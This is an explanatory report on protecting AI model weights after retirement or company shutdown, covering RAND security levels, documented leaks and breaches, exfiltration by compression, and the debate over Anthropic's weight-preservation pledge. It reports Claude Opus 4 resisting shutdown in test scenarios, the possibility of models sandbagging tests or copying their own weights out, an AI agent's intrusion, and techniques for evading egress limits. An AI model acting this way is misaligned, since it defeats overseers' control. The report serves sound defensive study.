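# Security of AI Model Weights When Models Are Retired or Developers Shut Down

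## What has to be guarded after an AI model is switched off?

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a set of computer files. These files mostly contain weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. When a developer withdraws a model, customers can no longer send it requests, but the files remain until somebody deletes them. Anyone who copies them before then can run the model privately, given enough computing power.

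Unauthorized copying of a model's weights might become more likely when the model is retired as planned, when the company that owns it fails, or when a government orders it shut down. Nobody has yet documented a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) losing weights by going out of business. The closest precedents come from weapons programmes that shrank, especially after the Soviet Union collapsed.

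### The files, and what a thief needs besides them

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the US research organisation RAND in 2024, is the standard study of weight theft and draws on interviews with about thirty specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry. It puts the size of a frontier model's weights in the terabytes. A model's size is the number of weights times the bytes used to store each one, so a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive and takes about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Engineers often store each weight in half a byte to make a model cheaper to run, though this lowers its quality somewhat. A thief can do the same before copying the weights, which reduces the two terabytes to half a terabyte.

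According to RAND, a thief needs only two more things to run the stolen model: computing power for inference (producing answers) and the model's architecture (how the weights fit together). In 2024, RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are fragments of words. The architecture is a far smaller secret than the weights, and an engineer can remember it or an outsider may be able to infer it from the weights. Training a comparable model from scratch is far more expensive, with computing alone reported to have cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

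A developer's know-how is harder to locate than its model weights, which are a single digital object. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes know-how as spread over source code, documents, experimental systems and people, and some of it can leak in a short conversation. When a company lays people off, they inevitably take know-how with them, but the weights get out only if somebody copies them.

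Whoever holds the files can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and no one else can switch it off. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares stolen weights to weights that a developer has published for download, because nobody can recall either. Stolen weights may be worse, since closed models are on average more capable and a thief has no reputation or licence to lose.

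### From deprecation to deletion

Developers end a model's life in stages but do not agree on the names. According to vale.rocks' *AI Model History is Being Lost*, an essay on the disappearance of older models, OpenAI calls a model deprecated once nobody can use it, whereas Anthropic uses the word for a model that existing users can still reach and calls it retired after that. Anthropic's usage is the more helpful one, with two further stages added:

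- Deprecation is notice that a model will be withdrawn, given while it is still available.
- Retirement is the end of its availability to users.
- Storage is whatever the developer does with the files afterwards.
- Deletion is the destruction of every copy. If the copies are encrypted, destroying every copy of the key has the same effect, a method known as cryptographic erasure.

When a developer retires a model, it stops sending requests to the model and gives the hardware to another one, but the weights can still be stolen until they are deleted. The vale.rocks essay describes the first ChatGPT model as "gone". The public can no longer use it, but OpenAI may still have the files. Anthropic has pledged to keep the weights of the models it has released. The essay also lists weak safeguards among the reasons companies retire models. If so, the files in storage may include some of the models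 that are easiest to misuse.

A model's weights usually exist in many sets of files. RAND considers five environments in which a model needs protection: training, research on the trained model, the developer's own internal use, the public service, and the premises of other organisations that run the model themselves. Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are snapshots that engineers save so that they can resume after a crash, and the late ones are nearly as good as the finished model. The public service may need copies in several data centres, often on machines that belong to a cloud partner, and there are also backups. Outside evaluators may hold copies too, if the developer gave them the files rather than remote access.

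Some copies of a model are more dangerous than the released product. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained harmful versions to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Bengio and colleagues report that these versions fell short of OpenAI's threshold for high capability. A similar test on a stronger closed model would leave behind a copy of the weights with the safeguards already removed.

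Retiring a model reliably removes its weights only from the servers that ran the public service, and even there someone has to wipe the disks. Other copies remain until someone remembers to delete them. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" as a separate route of attack, because securing one copy does not protect a forgotten one elsewhere. It considers moving all copies onto a few monitored systems a precondition for many other defences. Finding every copy is much easier while the people who made them still work at the developer.

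### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades protection by the strongest attacker a system should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples | Some measures that begin at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks | Access controls, an access log, encryption where practical |
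| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups pursuing a low priority | Weights on servers only, managed encryption keys, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal hacking groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central storage, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by more than one person |
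| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Operations that a top cyber power can run more than 100 times a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations such a state cares about most | Storage on a network with no outside connection, no spare route to the encryption keys |

The hardware limit at SL4 makes large weight files slow to steal. If the storage system can send out only one megabit per second, copying two terabytes takes about six months instead of an afternoon. RAND's interviewees disagreed about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and severely disruptive to legitimate work.

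The security levels cover insiders (people whose jobs give them access to what they steal) only from SL3 up. RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks to a system at SL2, which is not meant to stop them. The experts broadly agreed about the danger, but some thought weights cannot be safe unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

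Much of what a security level requires is ongoing work by people. SL2 calls for qualified security staff to be available at all times, and SL3 calls for people to review sensitive access by hand and for continual test break-ins. A developer that reaches SL3 will therefore lose it if these staff leave, even if every lock and encrypted disk is still in place.

Frontier developers appear to fall short of SL5, which RAND judged impossible in 2024. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, but noted that none of this is public. More recent evidence points the same way. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than twenty leaders and experts what the field most needed. The ten most important items included deterring states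 from stealing AI assets, keeping weights encrypted even while chips are working on them, and building a tamper-proof hardware module for weights. RAND had already included encryption during use in SL4 and recommended developing tamper-proof hardware for SL5. The paper discloses that several contributors work for a company that sells security assessments to AI developers, so readers might discount its urgency a little. Even so, these measures would probably not be on the list if frontier developers already had them in general use.

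### What a window is

A retired model loses value as newer models, some free to download, catch up with it. Its protection can also weaken as staff leave and attention moves elsewhere. A window is a period when the model's protection falls faster than its value.

Suppose a model is worth 100 units to a thief and would cost 100 to steal, so the thief has no reason to try. Three months after retirement, the model is worth 80. If security is as good as before, stealing it would cost more than it is worth. If half the security team has left and the cost has dropped to 40, the model is worth twice what it would cost to steal. Nobody can measure either quantity well, but the factors that affect them are easy enough to observe: how many people have access, who reads the logs, how many copies exist, and how far the model is still ahead of freely available ones.

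In a planned retirement, the developer chooses the date, still has its staff and revenue, and may even improve protection by taking the files offline. A failing company may lack the money and staff to protect its weights, which are among the assets that creditors will want to sell. A government can order a healthy company to switch off a model without notice, and the company must then guard a model it is not allowed to use.

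### Known thefts and leaks

Model weights can be stolen by someone who has no right to copy them, or leaked by a person or organisation to whom the developer gave a copy. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. A year and a half earlier, RAND had counted at least one definite case, and a second arguable one, of a developer permanently losing control of a leading model's weights. These findings are compatible because RAND's cases were leaks.

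The clear case is LLaMA, a language model that Meta gave to people who applied for access in early 2023. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) dates its spread to the general public to 3 March. No one had to break into Meta, because many people outside the company already had the weights. Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down, but on 18 July it released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download. RAND's arguable case is a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

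The finding about theft now needs qualifying because of two breaches at Fireworks AI, a US company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October 2026, the company discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. On 9 November, it announced that the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, specifies that this meant incomplete model weights. In the second breach, on 24 October, attackers went through an outside cloud provider to reach Fireworks' development machines, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026).

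This is the nearest thing to a documented theft of closed weights so far, but the announcement describes access to the models and does not establish that anyone took them. "Incomplete" could mean an unfinished training run, which may work to some degree, or part of a file, which will not. No frontier developer's model is reported to be among those affected. Investigators linked the October credential theft to a criminal group seeking money, and Fireworks said its breaches were part of a wave of attacks that usually aim to resell access to models at the victim's expense. The case does show that criminals can reach weights through a company that only hosts them, and through that company's own suppliers. Fireworks warned one customer, Notion, on 2 November, more than a week after the intrusions, and Notion then cut its connection and deleted its data from Fireworks' systems.

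Two other events in 2026 should be classed separately. In July, an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and credentials, and no sign of tampering with public models, which anyone could already download. In September, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies accused six firms based in China of extracting capabilities from American models by distillation, which means asking a model questions on a huge scale and training another model on the answers. Distillation copies no files and works only while the model is answering, so retirement ends it, but a retired model's files can still be stolen.

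The short list of incidents is weak evidence of safety. Copying weights from a server leaves every file in place, so the theft is harder to notice than a drum of uranium missing from a store. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Even an active search can miss things at first. 林 points out that Fireworks' original notice in October reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models.

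## Is a retired model easier to steal, and is it still worth stealing?

To decide how carefully to guard a retired model, a developer needs to estimate how likely it is that somebody will copy the weights over the next year (the model's exposure) and how much damage the copy would do (roughly, its value to a thief). Multiplying the two gives the expected loss. With a 1 percent chance of theft, the expected loss is $5 million if losing the model would cost $500 million, and $50,000 if losing it would cost $5 million. Thieves make less effort to steal less valuable files, so a fall in the model's value also reduces its exposure somewhat.

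### What changes on the servers

Weights are most exposed while customers are using the model. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) contrasts this with training, when the weights keep changing and stay inside a few tightly managed clusters of machines. Once the model is in service, its weights no longer change, and they sit in the memory of many rented machines for as long as it runs. The developer controls the software on these machines but has little control over the surrounding hardware or who else rents space nearby. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of security controls, also calls deployed models prime targets because they connect to outside networks.

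Encryption offers limited protection here because the chips need unencrypted weights to run the model. Some chips offer confidential computing, a hardware feature that isolates a computation from the machine's owner. Jain and colleagues report that it adds 10 to 20 percent in delay and that most models run without it. Even with confidential computing, the weights are unencrypted in the chips' memory, protected by an access control. Jain and colleagues are proposing their own software defence, so they have some reason to emphasise the weaknesses of other defences.

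Retirement removes most of this exposure if someone wipes the serving machines. The developer can keep the remaining copies as encrypted files on a server with no outside connection. The measures RAND recommends for stored weights, such as hardware encryption, are easier to apply to a file nobody is using.

Monitoring also gets easier after retirement. Machines read the weights of a model in service all day, so the developer has to distinguish a theft from ordinary traffic. Stored weights should go months without anyone opening them, so a person can investigate every access.

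Encrypting the weights shifts part of the problem to protecting the key. A typical key is 32 bytes, short enough to copy onto a scrap of paper, so limiting how fast data can leave the building doesn't protect it. The developer has to store the key separately from the encrypted files and preferably keep it from the people who look after those files.

### How long it takes to copy a model

Compression may make RAND's proposed limit on outgoing data much less effective than the earlier example suggested. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker could shrink a model's weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality. At one megabit per second, the two terabytes in the earlier example would then take under 12 days to leave a data centre with sixteenfold compression, or under two days with hundredfold compression,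 instead of about six months.

The time a theft takes matters because each extra day gives the developer another chance to notice it. If that chance is 1 percent a day, a thief who needs six months will finish unnoticed about 16 percent of the time, compared with about 89 percent for one who needs 12 days.

The sixteenfold figure comes from an experiment on a model with 1.5 billion weights, several hundred times smaller than the trillion-weight model in the example. The higher figures are extrapolations, because larger models seem to compress better. The danger for frontier models could therefore be greater than the experiment suggests, but Brown and colleagues did not test one.

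They also assumed a thief who takes the weights from a server that is still answering customers. Any limit on that server's outgoing data has to leave room for the answers. A store of retired models has no customers, so the developer can set its limit close to zero or disconnect it. Compression then mainly helps an insider who carries the files out by hand, and only a little, since two terabytes already fit on a portable drive.

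Brown and colleagues studied three kinds of defence:

- making the weights harder to compress
- making them harder for an intruder to find
- hiding a forensic watermark in them, so that the owner can recognise a stolen copy later

They thought all three were promising but preferred the watermark, which was effective and cheap. It would suit retired models well because a developer that put a different mark in each copy before archiving it could tell which store a leaked file came from. However, a watermark doesn't prevent theft, and it won't expose a thief who runs the weights privately and shows them to no one.

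### Copies that outlast the retirement date

Retirement makes a model easier to steal in some ways. While a model is in public use, engineers have to know which machines hold it so they can update them. After retirement nobody needs to keep track, and the records go out of date. Engineers who could load the model for customers, and automated accounts that moved its files, also keep their access until somebody revokes it. Nobody appears to have published figures on how often AI developers leave such permissions in place, but internal credentials do get misused, which is how the October breaches at Fireworks AI began.

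Business partners are better documented. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists retirement dates for the platforms that Anthropic operates itself. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude on platforms of their own, and they set their own dates. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives the schedule for Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud business offers other companies' models. The two sets of dates can be more than a year apart:

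| Model | Retired by Anthropic | Latest end date announced for Bedrock | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 21 July 2025 | 27 November 2026 (Canada) | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 28 October 2025 | 13 November 2026 (parts of Asia) | 12 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 20 April 2026 | 27 November 2026 (Canada) | 7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 8 January 2027 | 5 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 8 April 2027 | 4 months |

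The gap is sometimes trivial. Soracom, whose customers could use Claude Opus 3 through Bedrock, announced that Bedrock support for the model would end on 15 January 2026, ten days after Anthropic's own retirement date.

Amazon restricts a model in its last months. New customers cannot start using it, existing ones may lose access after 15 days of inactivity, and the price may go up. These restrictions probably reduce the number of machines that hold the weights, but some must keep running until the end date. A customer can continue past that date under a private arrangement with the developer. For models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* still allows Amazon's end date to differ from the developer's. The one exception it names is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which follows OpenAI's schedule, so a developer and a partner can evidently agree on a common date.

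A developer may also keep serving a model after retiring it. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, it left the model available to paying users of its website, and to other developers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes this as an experiment that may not extend to other models, since the cost rises with each model served. Opus 3's weights therefore stayed on working servers, and their exposure to theft fell much less than the word "retired" suggests.

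### Which effect should win

Retiring a model should reduce the risk of theft if the developer is solvent and careful. Suppose that the serving machines contribute a 2 percent chance of theft per year and all the other copies together contribute 1 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones. Retirement removes the 2 percent, so neglect would have to triple the risk to the remaining copies to bring the total back to 3 percent. A solvent developer has little reason to let that happen, because it already employs a security team to protect the more valuable successor model. If the old and new weights are in the same store, the same guards and alarms protect both at almost no extra cost.

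This argument assumes that serving accounts for most of the theft risk, which is open to doubt. The intruders at Fireworks reached incomplete models on development machines, and insiders may be able to reach storage as easily as the public service. If serving contributes a 1 percent risk and the other copies 2 percent, neglect only has to raise the risk to those copies by half to cancel the benefit of ending service. Even then, the developer reduces its overall risk if it cleans up properly, mainly by finding the copies, withdrawing permissions and getting partners to do the same. A developer that announces a retirement and does none of this could well be more exposed than before.

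### How fast the value falls

How long a retired model keeps its value depends largely on how long it stays ahead of the best open-weight models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, Time, July 2026) reported that open models were widely seen as three to six months behind.

The newest measurement falls at the short end of that range. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models' scores on an index of general ability with the dates when a publicly available closed model first reached the same scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

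The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model, and then it drops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Among earlier releases, Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at 71 days behind at its 2024 launch and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, at 130 days.

Other measures of general ability give slightly longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the period from January 2026, using its own index, which combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. This is close to Epoch AI's figure, although Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI and might be expected to favour a shorter lag.

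Open models are further behind at hacking, which matters because a criminal may want a stolen model for that purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models in mid-2026, including on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) gives a similar figure for a newer model, GLM-5.3. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, probably led all open-weight models in cyber capability at release but was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

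Planned retirements tend to come later than this. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after releasing it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months. It promises not to retire its newest models for at least a year after release. Even a ten-month lag, the top of AISI's older range, would have ended by then. So a model retired on schedule has usually lost its lead already, often several months earlier. Similarly, European Union rules exempt a model from some security duties if an open-weight model has overtaken it.

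Price is another reason for a thief to prefer the free model. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at its simulated networks would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far. A thief would not pay Anthropic's price, which presumably includes a profit, but would have to find the computing power for a model that may be expensive to run.

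Retired models lose value this way only while other companies keep publishing better ones. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing or fell much further behind, closed models would keep their value longer, and some would still be ahead of the best open models when their developers retired them.

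### Claude Opus 3 from release to retirement

Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it 22 months later, on 5 January 2026. The scores below come from the Epoch AI index, with uncertainty ranges in brackets. For scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released eight months apart, differ by about 8 points.

| Date | Event | Score of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2024 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 3 | 127 (124–132) |
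| 23 July 2024 | Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3.1-405B | 129 (126–134) |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 | 140 (137–145) |
| 12 March 2025 | Google publishes Gemma 3 27B | 131 (127–137) |
| 30 June 2025 | Anthropic gives notice that Opus 3 will retire | 127 |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek publishes V3.2 | 146 (143–152) |
| 5 January 2026 | Anthropic retires Opus 3 | 127 |

Opus 3 probably lost its lead over open models in July 2024, less than five months after its release. Llama 3.1-405B scored two points higher, but their ranges overlap so much that the two models may have been equal. DeepSeek-R1, released almost a year before Anthropic retired Opus 3, was clearly ahead, since the bottom of its range is well above the top of Opus 3's. By the retirement date, DeepSeek-V3.2 was about 19 points ahead of Opus 3.

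Much smaller models had caught up too. Gemma 3 27B appeared a year after Opus 3 and scored about the same or slightly higher. Its 27 billion weights take up less than 14 gigabytes at half a byte each, so the model fits on a good graphics card in a home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less.

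A thief looking for general ability would therefore have had no reason to steal Opus 3 in January 2026, or for most of the year before. The model's risk was low mainly because it was old. Retiring it reduced the risk much less, since Anthropic kept serving it.

A retired model can have value that test scores don't measure. Anthropic kept Opus 3 available partly because many users and researchers found its character compelling, and a devoted user might want a private copy that no company could switch off. Continued access weakens that motive but requires keeping the weights on servers, which seems a reasonable trade-off for a model this far behind.

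### Models that stay worth stealing

A retired model may still be worth stealing if it goes out of use before others have caught up with it. A developer might find a dangerous fault in it, or a government might order it off, as the United States did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, for example, on 9 June 2026, and by Raschka's figures, an open-weight model had passed it by 4 November at the latest. For up to five months, a thief who copied its weights in the first week could have had a better model than any available for download, whether or not Anthropic was still serving it.

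Claude Mythos Preview could become another such case. According to AISI, it was one of two models in April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since the institute began testing. Anthropic declared it deprecated two months later, on 9 June, but has not yet set a retirement date. An average lag is a poor guide to a model that is unusually good at one dangerous thing, and AISI warned that the lag it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

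Unreleased models are harder to judge because every lag above compares open models with publicly available closed ones. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer's best internal model is six months ahead of its public one, and open models are three months behind the public one, a stolen copy of the internal model could stay ahead of open models for nine months. Outsiders would also have trouble noticing when the developer stopped using an internal model. For example, Anthropic's promise of at least 60 days' notice before a retirement covers only publicly released models.

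Stealing a version without safeguards instead of the ordinary version saves a thief only a small amount of work, because the thief can often remove the ordinary version's refusals. In AISI's tests, the open-weight models rarely refused. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of the tasks, but repeating the request was enough to get past it. A version that the developer deliberately trained to be better at something harmful is more useful to a thief, because the extra skill may have taken expert effort and data that the thief lacks. Such a version can stay valuable for longer than the ordinary model, so developers should probably delete it soon after the tests they made it for.

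Private data does not lose value when a better model appears. Language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, and if the data included medical records or a company's correspondence, a thief may want the old model for those passages alone. The risk is probably greatest for versions that business customers have trained further on their own documents. Amazon lets customers keep using their existing customised versions while the underlying model approaches its end date. These versions need their own inventory, and the customer may know more than the developer about what is in them.

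Old weights can also help somebody build a new model because, as RAND notes, they can reveal some of the innovations that went into making them. This knowledge also ages, though perhaps more slowly. RAND cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace continued, a typical design from the time of Opus 3's release would have needed nearly seven times as much computing power as an up-to-date one by the time the model retired, and most of what a rival could learn from it would be obsolete. The weights could still reveal a good idea that nobody outside the developer had discovered in the meantime.

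A thief might also study an old model to attack its successor. They can use the stolen weights to search for inputs that defeat the model's refusals, for as long as necessary and without the developer seeing, then try those inputs on the current model. How many still work depends on how similar the two models are. A developer that reuses most of its training data and methods from one generation to the next therefore has more reason to guard its old weights than one that starts from scratch.

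## Should retired weights be kept or destroyed?

Deleting every copy of a retired model's weights would leave a thief nothing to steal, but developers have reasons to keep them. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it releases or puts to significant internal use.

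### Anthropic's reasons for keeping weights

Anthropic's safety reason for keeping weights comes from its own tests. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when a scenario offered none, it misbehaved to avoid being shut down. Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less worrying if their weights are kept.

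Anthropic also wants to keep weights because some users are attached to particular models, because researchers learn from comparing old models with new ones, and because models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. It calls the moral reason the most speculative. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have, describes Claude's moral status as "deeply uncertain".

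These reasons require different kinds of storage. Users need a model running on a server, while researchers need one they can load occasionally. The safety and moral reasons may require only that the files exist somewhere. A developer could therefore honour most of the pledge by keeping one encrypted file in a vault. But Anthropic's announcement sets no standard for protecting the files or for how many copies to keep, so a poorly guarded copy on an old server would also satisfy it.

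Anthropic describes the pledge as "a small and low-cost first step". *Model weight preservation*, an essay on AI welfare, cites estimates from three chatbots that storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost less than $100 a year. Chatbot estimates are poor evidence, but storing a few terabytes can't cost very much. Guarding the files for decades is the larger expense.

The essay questions whether storing weights does a model much good. If what matters morally is a single conversation, or the model running on one particular machine, then keeping the weights preserves it about as well as keeping a dead person's DNA preserves the person. The pledge would not reassure an AI system that reasoned this way, which also weakens the safety reason for making it. The essay still supports the pledge as a precedent for treating AI systems considerately.

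Models' own statements don't settle whether their weights should be kept or destroyed. Anthropic now interviews each model before retiring it and keeps the transcript. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement, and Claude Opus 3 described itself as "at peace". Anthropic cautions that such answers depend on the context of the interview and on how much the model trusts the company. Research is probably the strongest of the four reasons, since it doesn't depend on any theory about what models are or want.

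### What OpenAI has said

TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* reports OpenAI's best-known statement on the subject. When GPT-4 left ChatGPT in 2025, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on 1 May that the company would keep its weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians. He gave no date for handing over the drive and made no promise about other models. GPT-4 is now so far behind newer models that losing the drive would do little harm, but giving a newer model's weights to historians would be unwise because historians are unlikely to have a security team.

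In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asks the company to publish a policy on what happens to weights after deprecation. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI has no such policy, since the user may have missed a published one or OpenAI may have an internal one.

For open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, whether the developer keeps or destroys its copy of the weights hardly affects security, because anyone can already download them.

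### Häggström's objection

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, accepts that Anthropic's reasons together make a considerable case for its pledge to preserve model weights. He finds the research reason uncontroversial and thinks the possibility of harming a model deserves some precaution. However, he rejects the safety reason. He argues that if a model might become dangerous without such a policy, the developer should not have built and released it.

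Häggström's main objection concerns a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. Developers' tests before release can miss abilities that could cause a catastrophe. A capable model might deliberately do badly on them, and people kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after it came out. Häggström imagines that somebody discovers, after a future Claude model has been in use for some time, that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons, breaking into computers or improving itself. Anthropic would have to switch it off at once. If it then kept the weights, an outsider might steal them, or the model or a related one might copy them out. Häggström concludes that Anthropic should break its pledge in that case, and that it should not have made the pledge if the case is reasonably likely.

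After a shutdown, a model that nobody is running cannot copy itself, because its stored weights are inert. Another AI system could still copy them if it had access to the storage, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents can get into computers they are not authorized to use. Taking the storage offline blocks other AI systems and most outside hackers, but insiders can still reach the machine in person.

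Häggström's last step, from breaking the pledge to never making it, is harder to accept, because Anthropic could instead promise to keep weights except when a model is too dangerous. One argument for an unconditional promise is that it might help a developer make deals with an AI system whose goals conflict with the developer's. *Model weight preservation* replies that nobody would believe an absolute promise, so one with safety exceptions may be more credible. The essay otherwise finds Häggström's concern "fairly compelling".

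An exception would also make a hurried decision easier. Without one, managers who have just discovered a dangerous ability must also decide whether to break the company's promise, which pushes them towards keeping the weights. A useful exception would specify who decides and require the company to announce any deletion.

### Offline storage with a deletion date

As a compromise, a reader of Häggström's essay proposed moving the dangerous model to an offline, maximum-security facility, letting safety researchers study it for a while, and perhaps setting a date for permanent deletion.

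Setting a deletion date helps less the sooner comparable models become freely available. Suppose the chance of theft is the same every year, and the harm a thief could do with the model halves every six months as such models appear. Then 94 percent of the expected harm falls in the first two years, and deleting the model after two years would prevent only the remaining 6 percent. If no comparable model were ever released, the harm a thief could do would stay constant, and deletion after two years would prevent about 80 percent of the harm expected over a decade.

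A deletion date matters most for a model with a rare and lasting ability. For a model that others will soon match, the developer has to protect the files in the first months or delete them straight away. If it waits two years to delete them, most of the risk will have passed and the files will be fairly harmless.

Researchers have good reasons to study a dangerous model. They may want to know why the tests missed its dangerous ability and whether its successors, which probably learned from much of the same data, have it too. If the model is good at finding software flaws, they could use it to find flaws before attackers do. But they can't do any of this with an encrypted file in a safe. They need chips inside the facility, unencrypted weights in the chips' memory, and people who are allowed in. The stored model is therefore easiest to steal during the period when research on it is most useful.

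A developer can reduce this conflict by keeping less than the full model. Records of the model's tests and answers may be enough for some research, and they are much less useful to a thief. The developer could also delete the weights but keep the training code and data, so that it could train a similar model later. A thief who stole those would still have to pay for the training. Retraining would not reproduce the model exactly, which may matter to devoted users and possibly to the model, but much less to someone studying how a dangerous ability arises.

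Häggström's argument therefore supports an exception to the pledge better than having no pledge. Most models that retire on schedule are already less capable than models anyone can download, so keeping them adds little danger. The exception would apply to a model well ahead of others in some dangerous ability, and the developer should need a specific research plan to justify keeping its weights. A developer cannot exactly restore a deleted model or take back a stolen one, but the theft of a sufficiently dangerous model could do far more damage than its deletion.

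### Models too dangerous to release

Häggström had in mind a model already in public use, but by late 2026 the question had also become pressing for unreleased models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) found that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and the sources said they had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and whether to train new ones at all.

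The sources are anonymous, but the companies' responses fit their account. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

Whether Anthropic's pledge covers such a model depends on how much the company has used it. The pledge applies only to models that have been released or put to significant internal use, so if Anthropic trains a model, finds it alarming and shelves it at once, it is free to delete the model. If staff work with the model for six months before losing confidence in it, Anthropic has promised to keep it. The announcement does not define "significant". According to Mills, one of the company's mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an unreleased research model, and it is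 unclear whether that would count as significant use. Anthropic therefore has to decide whether a model is too dangerous to keep before it has used the model enough to learn much about its dangers.

An unreleased model has no public users to miss it, but its research value may be unusually high if it is among the first models its developer could not control. It also stays worth stealing for longer than most models.

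"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. The risk of theft depends mainly on whether the model is running. A model for internal use sits on working servers, where engineers and AI agents may be able to reach it. Mills notes that companies could also sell some access to it through products for science or business, so it has much of the exposure of a released model. A shelved model can be moved to offline storage, provided that someone also finds the checkpoints and test versions left on research machines. The developer has paid to train the model and may hope to make it safe later, so it will be reluctant to delete it and will most likely keep it without deciding for how long.

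### How deletion works

When someone deletes a file in the ordinary way, the computer usually removes only the record of its location. The data stay on the drive until something overwrites them, and recovery software can often find them.

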